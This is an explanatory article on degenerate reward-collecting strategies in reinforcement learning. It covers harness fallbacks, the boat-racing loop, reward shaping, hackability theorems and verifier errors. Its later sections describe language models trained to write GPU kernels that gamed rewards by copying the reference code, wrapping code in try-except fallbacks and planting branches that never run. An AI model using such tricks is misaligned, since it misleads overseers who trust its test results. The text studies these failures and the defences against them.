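# Degenerate reward-collecting strategies in reinforcement learning, and the fallbacks and forced actions that enable them

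## Policies, rewards and the rules around them

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and reward. A program, called the policy, chooses actions and receives a score, called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the policy so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Policies sometimes score well without doing what their designers intended. In some cases, this is possible because the surrounding software has a rule that takes over when the policy fails to act or acts badly.

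One example comes from FrozenLake, a standard test game in which the player has to cross a four-by-four grid of slippery ice to reach a goal square. In *RLiD*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a small language model as the policy and let it name one of four moves. In one test they added labels that stood for no move. Whenever the model produced one of these, the software made a random move instead, without penalising the model. A random move sometimes leads towards the goal, so these unreadable answers could still earn reward. Over 30 rounds of training the policies often drifted towards unreadable answers, and in one run these took up 95 percent of the policy's probability. That run was extreme, as its group had started at about 61 percent by design and its updates had become numerically unstable.

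### States, actions and returns

The same game illustrates the basic terms. The state is the situation at a given moment, here the map and the player's square. An action is a choice available in that state, here a move up, down, left or right. The policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. An episode is one attempt at the task, here at most ten moves. Because the ice is slippery, a move goes in the intended direction only 80 percent of the time, so the same action in the same state can lead to different squares. Researchers call a problem of this form a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

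The return is the total reward of an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away is multiplied by about 0.35. Chen and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 1 in FrozenLake and gave a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, so every return was either 1 or 0.

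The goal of training is a policy with a high average return. The reward is the only part of that objective that represents the task the designers want done. If it represents the task poorly, nothing else in the mathematics corrects the error.

### How training changes a policy

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters, written $\theta$, directly. Once an episode is over, the algorithm compares its return with a baseline, an estimate of what the policy would ordinarily have earned. The difference is the advantage $\hat A$. For each action $a$ in a state $s$, the algorithm then takes a step of size $\alpha$:

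$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \hat A\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The gradient term points in the direction that makes action $a$ more probable in state $s$. When the return was above average, $\hat A$ is positive and the update moves in that direction. When the return was below average, $\hat A$ is negative and the update makes the action less probable. The formula does not account for why the return was high, so an action that caused the success and one that merely came before it get the same weight if they have the same advantage.

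The baseline can come from a critic, a second model that learns to predict returns. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, does without one. The policy makes several attempts at the same prompt, and the average over those attempts is the baseline. Attempt $i$, with return $R^{(i)}$, receives the advantage

$$\hat A^{(i)} = \frac{R^{(i)} - \bar R}{\sigma_R + \epsilon}$$

where $\bar R$ is the group's mean return, $\sigma_R$ its standard deviation and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed with reward 1 and the rest score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight attempts score the same, every advantage is zero and the prompt teaches the policy nothing. GRPO was built to cut the cost of training a critic, and it now has many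 variants, some of which drop the division by $\sigma_R$.

An older family of methods learns action values instead. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and carrying on from there. The policy then mostly picks the action with the highest estimate and now and then tries another, to keep exploring. Both Sarsa and Q-learning revise the estimate after every step, by moving it part of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of what comes next. Sarsa takes "what comes next" to be the action $a'$ that the policy really chooses in the next state $s'$:

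$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

The name lists the ingredients: state, action, reward, state, action. Q-learning assumes the best available next action, whatever the policy goes on to do:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Suppose the next state has one good move worth 1 and one bad move worth 0, and the policy picks the good move nine times in ten. With no discount, Q-learning values reaching that state at 1, while Sarsa's estimate settles around 0.9. The gap grows when the policy's best choice is carried out less often, for example because software overrides the policy.

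### Language models as policies

These terms apply to language models with little change. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes the model as the policy, the text so far as the state, and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action. When the model works as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps, counting a whole tool call as one action is often more useful. Such an agent sees only part of its environment, so it chooses actions based on the history of what it has done and seen.

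Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), a coding agent, has a typical design. The model gets a software project with a bug to fix and four tools, which let it run shell commands, search files, edit files, and call "finish". Calling "finish" is a stop action, which the policy uses to mark the task as done and end the episode. The training software then runs a selection of the project's tests on the changed code. The reward is 1 if all of them pass within five minutes and 0 otherwise.

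*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as training a model's judgment against a program, such as a unit test or an exact-match check, rather than the learned model of human preferences used in other forms of training. A program takes little compute to run and returns the same result each time, but it checks only the conditions written into it.

The model writes text, which must then be converted into an action. This step isn't needed in a board game where the player chooses from a fixed set of moves. *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2025) defines the step as a function that maps the model's text either to a valid action or to a special symbol for "no valid action". The environment receives only the function's output, but Chen and colleagues point out that ordinary token-level training assigns the advantage to every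 token the model wrote.

### The training harness

The parser is one part of a larger layer of software between the policy and its environment. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, define an agent harness as the software that builds the text the model sees, executes the model's actions, and determines when the episode ends. They ran five models under five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times per combination. The choice of harness and its fit with the particular model together accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores. They conclude that a score is a property of the combination of model and harness. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) includes limits, checks and deterministic actions among the defining parts, and distinguishes an agent harness from an evaluation harness, which acts only after the task is over. In training, the two merge because the result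 of the evaluation is the reward. "Training harness" therefore means all of the software around the policy that executes its actions, applies limits and substitutions, and computes the reward.

Agents now often train inside the harness that will run them in deployment. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model then acts on the environment only through the harness. The harness runs the tools and the loop, and the training system receives only a series of prompts and responses.

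The harness can also shift the average reward that GRPO uses as its baseline. When the harness summarises a long history or starts a helper agent, it splits one attempt into several training samples. If an attempt with reward 1 is split into three samples and an attempt with reward 0 stays whole, the average reward is 1/2 over attempts but 3/4 over samples. He et al. argue for averaging over attempts so that the harness's internal operations don't affect the baseline. In their coding runs, an attempt produced 2.4 samples on average.

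Because of this layer, we need to distinguish the proposed action, which the policy chose, from the executed action, which the harness carried out. The two are usually the same. A forced action is one that the harness imposed. Fallback is the wider category, covering whatever happens in place of an attempt at the task, whether a rule causes it or the policy chooses it. The harness can act for the policy at five points.

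- Unreadable output: when the parser finds no action in the text, the harness makes a random move, as in the FrozenLake test, or ends the episode with zero reward, as *Maco-RL* (2026) does for malformed tool calls.
- Invalid action: when the text names an action that the task does not allow at that moment, the harness puts a legal one in its place, as in the benchmark *LMAct* (2024), unless an action mask has already removed it from the choice.
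- Unsafe action: a shield blocks or replaces an action that would break a safety rule.
- Exhausted budget: when the time, steps or tokens run out, the harness cuts the episode off and in some designs makes the policy answer on the spot.
- Automatic ending: the harness closes the episode when some event occurs, as in the network-defence game of Kunz, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents*, which stops once the defender has let the network's availability fall below 60 percent.

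### Why engineers add such rules

Some limits on episodes are meant to save computing time and speed up training. An agent stuck in a loop will use a processor for as long as it is allowed to. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) caps both the time per step and the length of an episode, for efficiency and to prevent endless loops. DeepSWE ran 512 software containers in parallel at each training step, and Together AI cut the time allowed for tests to five minutes, compared with thirty in the official evaluation, to speed up training.

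Other rules prevent damage. A half-trained policy that controls a robot or a vehicle can break things, and control engineers have long paired untrusted controllers with trusted ones. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) surveys such designs, including the Simplex architecture, which switches from an unverified controller to a certified backup when a monitor predicts a loss of safety. In software, the damage may instead be to the training run. The simulator that Kunz and colleagues used crashed on any invalid action, and most actions were invalid. Standard training libraries don't account for such restrictions, so the team wrote a wrapper that replaced invalid attacks with random valid ones.

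The third reason is that a model early in training needs help to make progress. Chen and colleagues trained a small language model to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and to write a short rationale before each move. At first, 86 percent of its outputs were unreadable. If each of these had ended the episode, about six in seven episodes would have stopped at the first move. Instead, the harness played a random move and subtracted 0.1 from the reward. Within 50 rounds, the unreadable share had fallen to about 1 percent. The penalty is an obvious difference from the FrozenLake test, but the game and the answer format also differed.

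Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues (2026), in *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique*, train a policy alongside an existing controller. At each step, one of the two chooses the action to execute. The controller chooses most actions early in training, and the policy's share rises until the controller is no longer used. The aim is to reach the goal often from the first episodes, so that the policy has successes to learn from.

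### Reward, and performance with and without the harness

Once a harness acts for the policy, "how well is it doing?" has three possible answers.

The training reward is the number the algorithm is designed to increase. Task performance is how well the policy does the intended task, measured independently of the reward, for instance with a separate check on new problems. The two can move in opposite directions. Verma reports a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

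Task performance has two values, one with the harness's rules in force and one without them. When the rules are off, software still carries out the policy's chosen actions, but it doesn't replace them or rescue the policy. An unreadable move then does nothing, and a missing answer counts as missing.

*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) shows how much a single rule can change a model's score. One trained model left 98 episodes of a task called RoboQuest unanswered. The researchers then added a rule that the harness would begin the model's last reply as a submission, so the model only had to fill in the answer. With no change to the model, it solved 21 of the 98, and accuracy rose from 58.8 to 63.0 percent. The rule had almost no effect on the model before this training, because it nearly always answered anyway. *Settle* (2026), a study of when models should stop reasoning,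 reports accuracy both without and with a forced answer, calling the two "natural" and "forced" accuracy. *LMAct* counts how often each model proposes an illegal action, because a model whose moves the harness keeps replacing can otherwise look like one that plays at random.

In the FrozenLake run, training reward and task performance with the harness are nearly the same, because the reward is for reaching the goal and the random moves that the harness substitutes for unreadable output sometimes get there. Without the substitution, a policy whose output is unreadable 95 percent of the time would move about once in twenty turns, and an episode allows only ten turns.

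Which value matters depends on what will run after training. Malaniya and colleagues keep their backup controller in place, so users get the performance with it. Bolychev and colleagues remove theirs, and they allow in their analysis for some loss when the policy runs without it.

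## What makes a strategy degenerate

A policy can earn training reward without doing its task for several reasons, and only some of them amount to a degenerate strategy. The term applies when three conditions hold together:

- The policy earns high training reward.
- It does little or none of the intended task.
- It has learned the behaviour and can repeat it.

Reward counts as high if it exceeds what the policy could get, at its present level of skill, by attempting the task. A beginner's strategy therefore counts if it collects more reward than the beginner's attempts at the task would, even if an expert at the task would get more. The second condition concerns task performance, which the designers measure separately from the reward.

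### The boat that did not race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known example, a policy that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players score by hitting targets along the route and get no direct reward for progress around the course, although most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced, and included the game in an internal benchmark of racing tasks.

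The trained policy steered the boat into an isolated lagoon, where it turned in a large circle and knocked over the same three targets, arriving each time just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way along the track. Its score still averaged 20 percent above that of human players, and was higher than the boat could get by completing the course in the normal way.

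All three conditions hold. The score was high, the boat didn't finish the race, and the timing of the laps shows a learned routine.

The FrozenLake run, in which a language model drifted towards unreadable answers, is a weaker case. Unreadable answers can compete with readable ones only while the model plays poorly, and they would count as failures only if no moves were substituted for them. The most extreme run also started with mostly unreadable output, so training produced only part of the behaviour.

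### Behaviour that looks similar

Incompetence also leaves the task undone, but it isn't degenerate, because it earns little reward. A boat that hit the bank and stayed there would fail to finish and would also score badly. Mediocre performance isn't degenerate either. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) notes that a policy can fall short of the best possible result without reward hacking, the usual name for gaining reward at the expense of the real objective.

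A degenerate strategy has to be learned. Suppose a fault in a simulator throws a robot over the finishing line once in ten thousand episodes. That episode earns a high reward for no useful work, but it is only an accident. It becomes a degenerate strategy if training makes the movements that trigger the fault more frequent.

An unexpected solution may be valid, and studying the behavior alone can't settle whether it is, because that depends on what the designers wanted. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) describe an experiment with Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot. The policy learned to turn cartwheels, and beat earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator. Cartwheels are an odd way of doing the task if the designers wanted only forward speed, but they might be useless if the designers wanted a way of running that a real machine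 could copy.

Tampering with the reward signal is harder to separate. A policy tampers when it corrupts the process that produces the reward, for instance by altering a sensor or the memory that stores the score. The CoastRunners boat did not tamper, because the game counted its points correctly. If a coding agent earns reward when a project's tests pass, writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers exploits what the tests leave out, while rewriting the program that reports the test results is tampering. Some cases fall in between, such as a robot that misled the learned model assigning its reward by placing itself between the camera and the object it had to grasp.

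Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking. They consider the boundary imprecise because a reward function could in principle forbid tampering if the state recorded the effects of the tampering. A tampering policy can meet all three conditions for a degenerate strategy. In most cases that involve fallbacks and forced actions, however, the policy leaves the reward computation intact and exploits what that computation rewards.

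Finally, a degenerate strategy already fails at the intended task during training, whereas other policies may do the task in training and pursue something else in new surroundings. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) mentions work on this second problem by Langosco and colleagues, who call it a failure of objective robustness. For example, a FrozenLake policy trained only on maps with the goal in the bottom right corner might learn to walk to that corner, wherever the goal is. It would earn its reward on the training maps by doing the task, and the fault would appear only once the goal moved.

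### The objection that reward defines the task

One objection is that no strategy can meet the definition, because reinforcement learning specifies the task only through the reward. A policy that maximises the reward is then optimal by definition, and calling it degenerate only criticises the choice of reward. On this view, the CoastRunners policy solved the problem that OpenAI gave it, and did so better than people do.

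The objection is mathematically correct. Nothing in the states, actions or returns marks the lagoon loop as a failure, so nobody could have detected it from the reward curve. But designers choose a reward for a purpose, and they can check whether the agent achieves that purpose without relying on the reward, as OpenAI could by watching whether the boat finished the race.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes a recent line of work that treats a reward function as possibly imperfect evidence of what its designer wanted. Engineers already judge rewards this way. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues developed eight simple checks for flaws in reward functions and applied them to published rewards for self-driving cars. They found flaws almost everywhere, which would have been impossible if each reward defined good driving.

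This reply works only if the designers can state the task without referring to the reward, preferably before they see the results. Otherwise anyone can call a surprising policy degenerate after the fact. Whether a policy is degenerate also depends on whose intentions count. Someone who only wanted points in CoastRunners would not consider the boat's strategy degenerate.

### When a reward is hackable

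Skalse and colleagues turn the disagreement between the two measures into a formal definition. The true reward represents what the designers want, and the proxy is the reward that training uses in its place. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the average return of a policy $\pi$ under the true reward, and $J_2(\pi)$ for its average return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

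$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Switching from policy $\pi'$ to policy $\pi$ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable.

The paper's example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room, but suppose the proxy gives a reward of 1 only for a clean attic. Cleaning just the attic then scores 1 under both rewards, while cleaning just the other two rooms scores 0 under the proxy and 2 under the true reward. The proxy and the true reward rank the two policies in opposite orders, so this pair of rewards is hackable.

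Now suppose the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen. If the robot must either always or never clean a given room, no reversal is possible, because the kitchen can make up for at most one other room. But a stochastic policy, which chooses its actions with certain probabilities, can clean a room only some of the time. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and nothing else earns an average of 0.5 under both rewards. A robot that always cleans just the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward. The first robot does better under the proxy and worse under the true reward, so allowing stochastic policies makes the rewards hackable.

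Skalse and colleagues prove that this is nearly unavoidable. A reward is trivial if it gives every policy the same return. Over the set of all stochastic policies, two non-trivial rewards are unhackable only if they rank every pair of policies identically. The paper's abstract shortens this to a requirement that one of the two rewards be constant, which omits the case of identical rankings.

A policy's average return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward for taking an action in a state times how often the policy takes that action there. With stochastic policies, a designer can adjust these frequencies smoothly in every direction that the environment permits. Unless both returns always increase in the same direction, some small adjustment raises one and lowers the other. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* rederives the theorem from this geometric comparison of directions.

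Skalse and colleagues show that for a finite set of policies, a non-trivial, unhackable proxy with a different ranking always exists. Their proof requires that the policies' visit frequencies not all lie on one line, a condition that their theorem omitted and the 2026 paper adds.

The theorem establishes that a reversed pair of policies exists, but it doesn't cover how a training algorithm moves through the space of policies, so it gives little information about which policies training reaches. In the cleaning example, the proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom is hackable over stochastic policies, but any policy that maximises it still cleans at least two of the three rooms.

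The definition also counts a reversal however small it is, and even if no training run would find it. A policy that solved climate change and washed no dishes would help make a dishwashing reward hackable, but a robot learning to wash dishes will not find that policy. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict and that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. *Correlated Proxies* calls the standard for an unhackable proxy clearly too restrictive.

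Considering only policies that score well on the proxy doesn't help, because the theorem still holds for the set of all policies within some fixed distance of the best proxy return, however small that distance is. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising hand-built proxy rewards led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. Hackability alone is therefore too weak a test to show that a strategy is degenerate, and one has to observe what a trained policy does.

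### Rewards that pay for going in circles

Reward shaping, the practice of adding extra reward to guide a policy towards a distant goal, often creates loopholes. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, used a form of Sarsa to train a policy to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, as quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they rewarded the policy for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The bicycle circled near its starting point with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

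On each lap, the bicycle earned reward while it moved closer to the goal and received no penalty while it moved away. If the goal lies outside the circle, a lap with a radius of 20 metres brings the bicycle 40 metres closer, and each new lap earns the reward for those 40 metres again.

Klassen reduces the problem to four squares in a row, with the goal beyond the last one. Each move between squares gives a reward of -1, and the final step into the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 for every move to the next square toward the goal. The table shows the effect of going one square forward and one square back, with no discounting.

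| Reward | Move forward | Move back | One lap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Bonus for approaching | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| Difference of potentials | +2 | −4 | −2 |

With the approach bonus, riding straight to the goal from the first square earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106. A policy that goes back and forth gains 1 per lap, so its total exceeds 106 after 106 laps and keeps growing.

The last row shows the remedy of Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and add to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$ the amount

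$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

On the track, the potentials could be −9, −6, −3 and 0 for the four squares, and 0 for the goal. Without discounting, a move forward then adds 3 and a move back subtracts 3. The bonuses in a lap therefore cancel, leaving only the penalty for the two moves.

The same cancellation works for any path. When we add up the shaping rewards over an episode of $T$ steps, every potential between the start and the end appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

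$$F(s_0,s_1) + \gamma F(s_1,s_2) + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} F(s_{T-1},s_T) = -\Phi(s_0) + \gamma^T\Phi(s_T).$$

When every episode ends at a potential of 0, the shaping terms in the return sum to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. On the track, this sum is 9 however many laps the bicycle makes on its way to the goal. Shaping therefore adds the same amount to every policy's return from a given start, so it doesn't change which policy is best.

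With discounting, a single lap can still yield a small shaping reward. For $\gamma = 0.99$, going forward from the second square and back again collects about 0.12 from the potentials. But the lap also delays the rest of the journey by two steps, which cancels this gain by reducing the shaping reward still to come from 6 to about 5.88.

Ng and colleagues also show that no other form of added reward comes with this guarantee unless the designer knows more about the problem, such as that the policy can't turn back. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that, without such knowledge, bonuses given at every step can favour longer episodes or a delayed ending. A one-time bonus for a milestone can't accumulate in this way, but it can still change which path yields the most reward.

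In its classical form, the guarantee holds only if the potential stays fixed during training, as Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. It also preserves the best policy under the original reward, even if the designers don't want that policy. In CoastRunners, the points for targets were the original reward, so adding a difference of potentials would not have removed the loop's advantage over ordinary racing.

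Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) tested both kinds of bonus in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, training policies to cross small grid worlds while seeing only the nearby squares. One version of the bonus rewarded every reduction in distance to the goal but did not penalize increases. Under this version, going back and forth between two neighbouring squares earned about 0.12 per lap of six actions. Repeated without end, this gives a discounted total of about 2.0, roughly as much as reaching the goal. None of the 20 runs with this bonus learned the task.

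### Optimum or trap

A degenerate strategy is an optimum if no other policy earns more training reward. It is a trap if another policy would earn more, but the small changes made during training don't lead to it.

The same loophole can produce either one. Take the four-square track with the approach bonus, and let the policy go back and forth for ever between the first two squares. Its discounted return is

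$$\frac{2-\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the loop is worth about 51 and riding straight to the goal earns about 103, so the loop is at worst a trap. With $\gamma = 0.999$ and the same squares, bonus and behaviour, the loop is worth about 501 and the direct ride about 106, so looping is optimal.

Better exploration may free a policy from a degenerate strategy that is only a trap, but if the strategy is the optimum, a better training algorithm will find it more reliably. Skalse and colleagues describe runs by other researchers in which the proxy and the true reward rose together at first, then the true reward collapsed while the proxy kept rising. They also note that some known cases of reward hacking were not optimal under the proxy.

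A designer can often tell the two apart by using the training reward to score a policy that does the task well. If that policy scores higher than the degenerate strategy, the degenerate strategy is a trap. In FrozenLake, a policy that chooses good moves will reach the goal more often than one that leaves its moves to chance, so the drift towards unreadable answers was a trap. In CoastRunners, the lagoon loop scored higher than completing the course normally. Some other trick might have scored higher still, but more training on the same score would not have favoured ordinary racing.

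Potential-based shaping doesn't change which policy is optimal, but it can still draw an agent towards a worse one during training. One of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid worlds contained lava, which ended the episode without any task reward. They based one potential on the straight-line distance to the goal. It was negative everywhere except at the end of an episode, where it was 0. Stepping into lava halfway along the path therefore brought an immediate shaping reward of about 0.5, compared with about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. The shaping rewards add up to the same total over a whole episode whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so dying is never the best policy. Even so, this potential more than doubled the number of deaths early in training.

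In another of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid worlds, which had no lava, some runs got stuck in loops and never learned the task. These runs used a potential based on the shortest path around the walls, which gave a small bonus at every step, even if the policy only turned on the spot. To test whether this bonus caused the loops, Khabibullaev and Dandekar shifted the potential so that it penalized standing still, but the loops remained. Looping was not optimal, because reaching the goal earned a higher discounted return. The bonus alone doesn't explain the loops, so they may have been a failure to learn rather than a way of collecting reward.

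## Why training settles on the easy reward

A policy-gradient algorithm learns only from attempts that the current policy makes, so a strategy that never appears in those attempts can't influence training, however much reward it would earn. If the policy already takes a shortcut occasionally, and the shortcut earns more than the policy's average, training makes it more frequent. Attempts that might have led to a better strategy then become rarer.

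### Waiting for a scripted answer

Suppose a policy has to answer a question with two possible answers. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. Each step without an answer subtracts 0.02, whether or not the policy uses it to read a clue. After five steps without an answer, the harness submits a scripted answer, which is right 80 percent of the time.

| Strategy | Chance of a correct answer | Cost of steps | Average return |
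|---|---|---|---|
| Read the clue and use it | 90% | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Wait for the scripted answer | 80% | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Guess at once | 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Read the clue and ignore it | 50% | 0.02 | 0.48 |

The best strategy is to read the clue and act on it. Early in training, an agent that reads clues mostly ignores what they say, so reading lowers its reward by 0.02 and gains it nothing. Waiting requires no skill and yields a reward of 0.70 from the start.

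Let $u$ be the probability that the policy uses a clue it has read. Reading is then worth $0.48 + 0.40u$ on average, which is better than guessing when $u$ exceeds 5 percent but better than waiting only when $u$ exceeds 55 percent.

A policy that guesses, reads and waits equally often, and uses 5 percent of the clues it reads, has an average return of about 0.57. Waiting therefore has an average advantage of about +0.13 and reading one of about −0.07, so training makes waiting more frequent and reading less frequent. The policy also learns to use clues, because using one earns 0.40 more than ignoring it, but only one attempt in sixty reads a clue and uses it. If every choice has its own adjustable parameter, the preference for waiting over reading at first grows about five times as fast as the preference for using clues over ignoring them. Learning to use clues slows further as reading becomes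 rarer, and almost stops when the policy nearly always waits.

Waiting is a trap here because another strategy earns 0.88. Five steps of waiting reduce the reward by 0.10, so waiting is the best strategy only if the scripted answer is right more than 98 percent of the time. But waiting beats guessing once the script is right more than 60 percent of the time. If the script's accuracy falls between those two values, waiting can attract an agent early in training even though it isn't the best strategy.

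The blog post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* gives a smaller example. A language model receives a reward of 1 for continuing a sentence with "wedding" and 0.5 for "party", while a sentence about a party at a particular restaurant would receive 2. If the model never happens to write the restaurant sentence, training keeps pushing the probability of "wedding" toward 1. The post attributes this to the advantage formula, which lowers the probability of any action whose reward is below the policy's current average. Commenters replied that the real cause is too little exploration.

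Both sides of the argument are partly right about the waiting example. The formula penalises clumsy reading, an early stage of the best strategy. But it would strongly favour skilled reading, with an advantage of about +0.31, if the policy read skilfully often enough for the effect to matter.

### When shortcuts crowd out correct answers

The same competition occurs when a shortcut earns exactly the same reward as a correct answer. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyse training in which the verifier, a program that checks answers, accepts some wrong ones. They sort responses into correct ones ($G$), hacks ($H$), which are wrong but accepted, and rejected ones ($N$). Let $p$ be the share of all responses that the verifier accepts, and $q$ the share of accepted responses that are hacks. The average reward equals $p$, so it does not depend on $q$.

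For each group, let $\bar s$ be the gradient of the logarithm of the group's probability, which points towards making that group more common. With exact gradients and very small steps, the log-odds of a hack against a correct answer, $z = \log(p_H/p_G)$, change at the rate

$$\dot z = p(1-p)\left[(\bar s_H - \bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G - \bar s_N) + q\,\lVert \bar s_H - \bar s_G\rVert^2\right].$$

The hacked share grows exactly when the bracket is positive. The term with $q$, which Moya and colleagues call hack bias, is never negative. It arises because hacks contribute to the update in proportion to how often they occur among the accepted responses. The other term, correctness-to-hack leakage, is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers. Leakage can also be negative, and may then outweigh the bias.

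In the simplest case, each of the three groups has one parameter of its own. The leakage is then −1 and the hack bias is $2q$, so the hacked share grows only if hacks already make up more than half of the accepted responses. Both kinds of response earn the same reward, and training increases the share of whichever is more common.

A larger hacked share increases the hack bias, which creates a feedback loop. But the gradients also change during training, so a hacked share that is growing at one moment may shrink later. In a language model, the groups share parameters, so a hack can spread from a share much smaller than one half if learning to solve the task also moves the model towards the hack.

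### Kernels that fall back on the reference

A well-documented case comes from training models to write GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on graphics processors. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, gave a model a working program written with the PyTorch library and asked for a faster replacement in CUDA, a lower-level language. An incorrect kernel scored 0. A correct one scored

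$$S = 0.3 + \frac{\text{running time of the reference}}{\text{running time of the kernel}}.$$

In early experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, the policy often ran the reference program. It copied the program's PyTorch code, or inherited the code and added nothing. It also in effect wrote its own fallback by putting CUDA code inside a try-except block, a Python construction that switches to other code if the first piece raises an error. Here the other code called PyTorch, so the program still returned the right result if the CUDA code crashed.

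A copy of the reference runs at the same speed, so it scores about 1.3. An expert kernel twice as fast would score 2.3, so copying was never the best available strategy, but the small model could hardly write a working kernel.

Baronio and colleagues attribute the outcome to how GRPO normalises rewards. When every honest kernel fails, the copied kernel is likely to be the only sample with a positive reward, and dividing by the standard deviation gives it a very large advantage. The team sampled 16 responses per task. If one copy scores 1.3 and the other fifteen score 0, the copy's advantage is about 3.9. A score of 0.13 would give the same advantage, because the division removes the scale of the reward. If eight honest kernels had also scored 1.3, the copy's advantage would have been only about 0.9.

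The team switched to QwQ-32B, a stronger model that could write some correct kernels from the start, but it took a subtler shortcut. On tasks that required merging several operations into one kernel, it merged the simple ones and left the computationally heavy one, such as a convolution, in PyTorch. The team then gave a reward of 0 to any response that used PyTorch's neural-network functions or contained the words "try", "except" or "pass". These checks are crude, since legitimate code may also contain those words, but they removed the reward for all the fallbacks described above.

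With these measures and training over several rounds of revision, the share of test tasks for which the model found a correct kernel in 16 tries rose from 56 to 82 percent. The average speed of the best kernels rose from 0.53 to 1.10 times that of the reference. The team changed both the model and the checks, so these results don't show how much each contributed.

The model also preferred safe rewards when it wasn't cheating. When the team raised the bonus for correctness from 0.3 to 1, the model concentrated on producing correct kernels and explored fewer ways of making them fast. When the team rewarded intermediate steps such as successful compilation, the model produced kernels that compiled but did not work.

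Similar fallbacks appeared in later kernel projects. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) lists six kinds of hack. In "ghost optimization", the program contains an optimised branch, but the condition for running it is never met, so the baseline operator always runs instead. Other programs compute the result with standard functions and then pass it through a custom kernel that only copies it or adds zero.

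Tehrani and colleagues' main defence traces which functions the program refers to and gives no reward if none of them is a custom kernel. A kernel in a branch that never runs would pass this test, because the program still refers to it, so they also have a second language model read the code. They also say that training must start with a capable model, since a model whose kernels nearly all fail to compile keeps getting zero reward and learns nothing. If such a model finds one shortcut that works, that shortcut is the only behaviour training reinforces.

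Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Kernel*, measured how common such shortcuts are. An earlier model, AutoTriton, was trained with a rule that gave no reward to code without a declared kernel. About 10 percent of its programs on one set of tasks were still hacks, for example because they declared a kernel and never called it. Liu and colleagues instead recorded which kernels ran, and marked a program as incorrect if none did. With this check, the share of hacks from their 14-billion-parameter model fell during training from about 20 to about 3 percent on a second set of tasks. On the set where AutoTriton had reached 10 percent, the share was 1.7 percent. In a run without the check, progress stopped after about 50 training steps.

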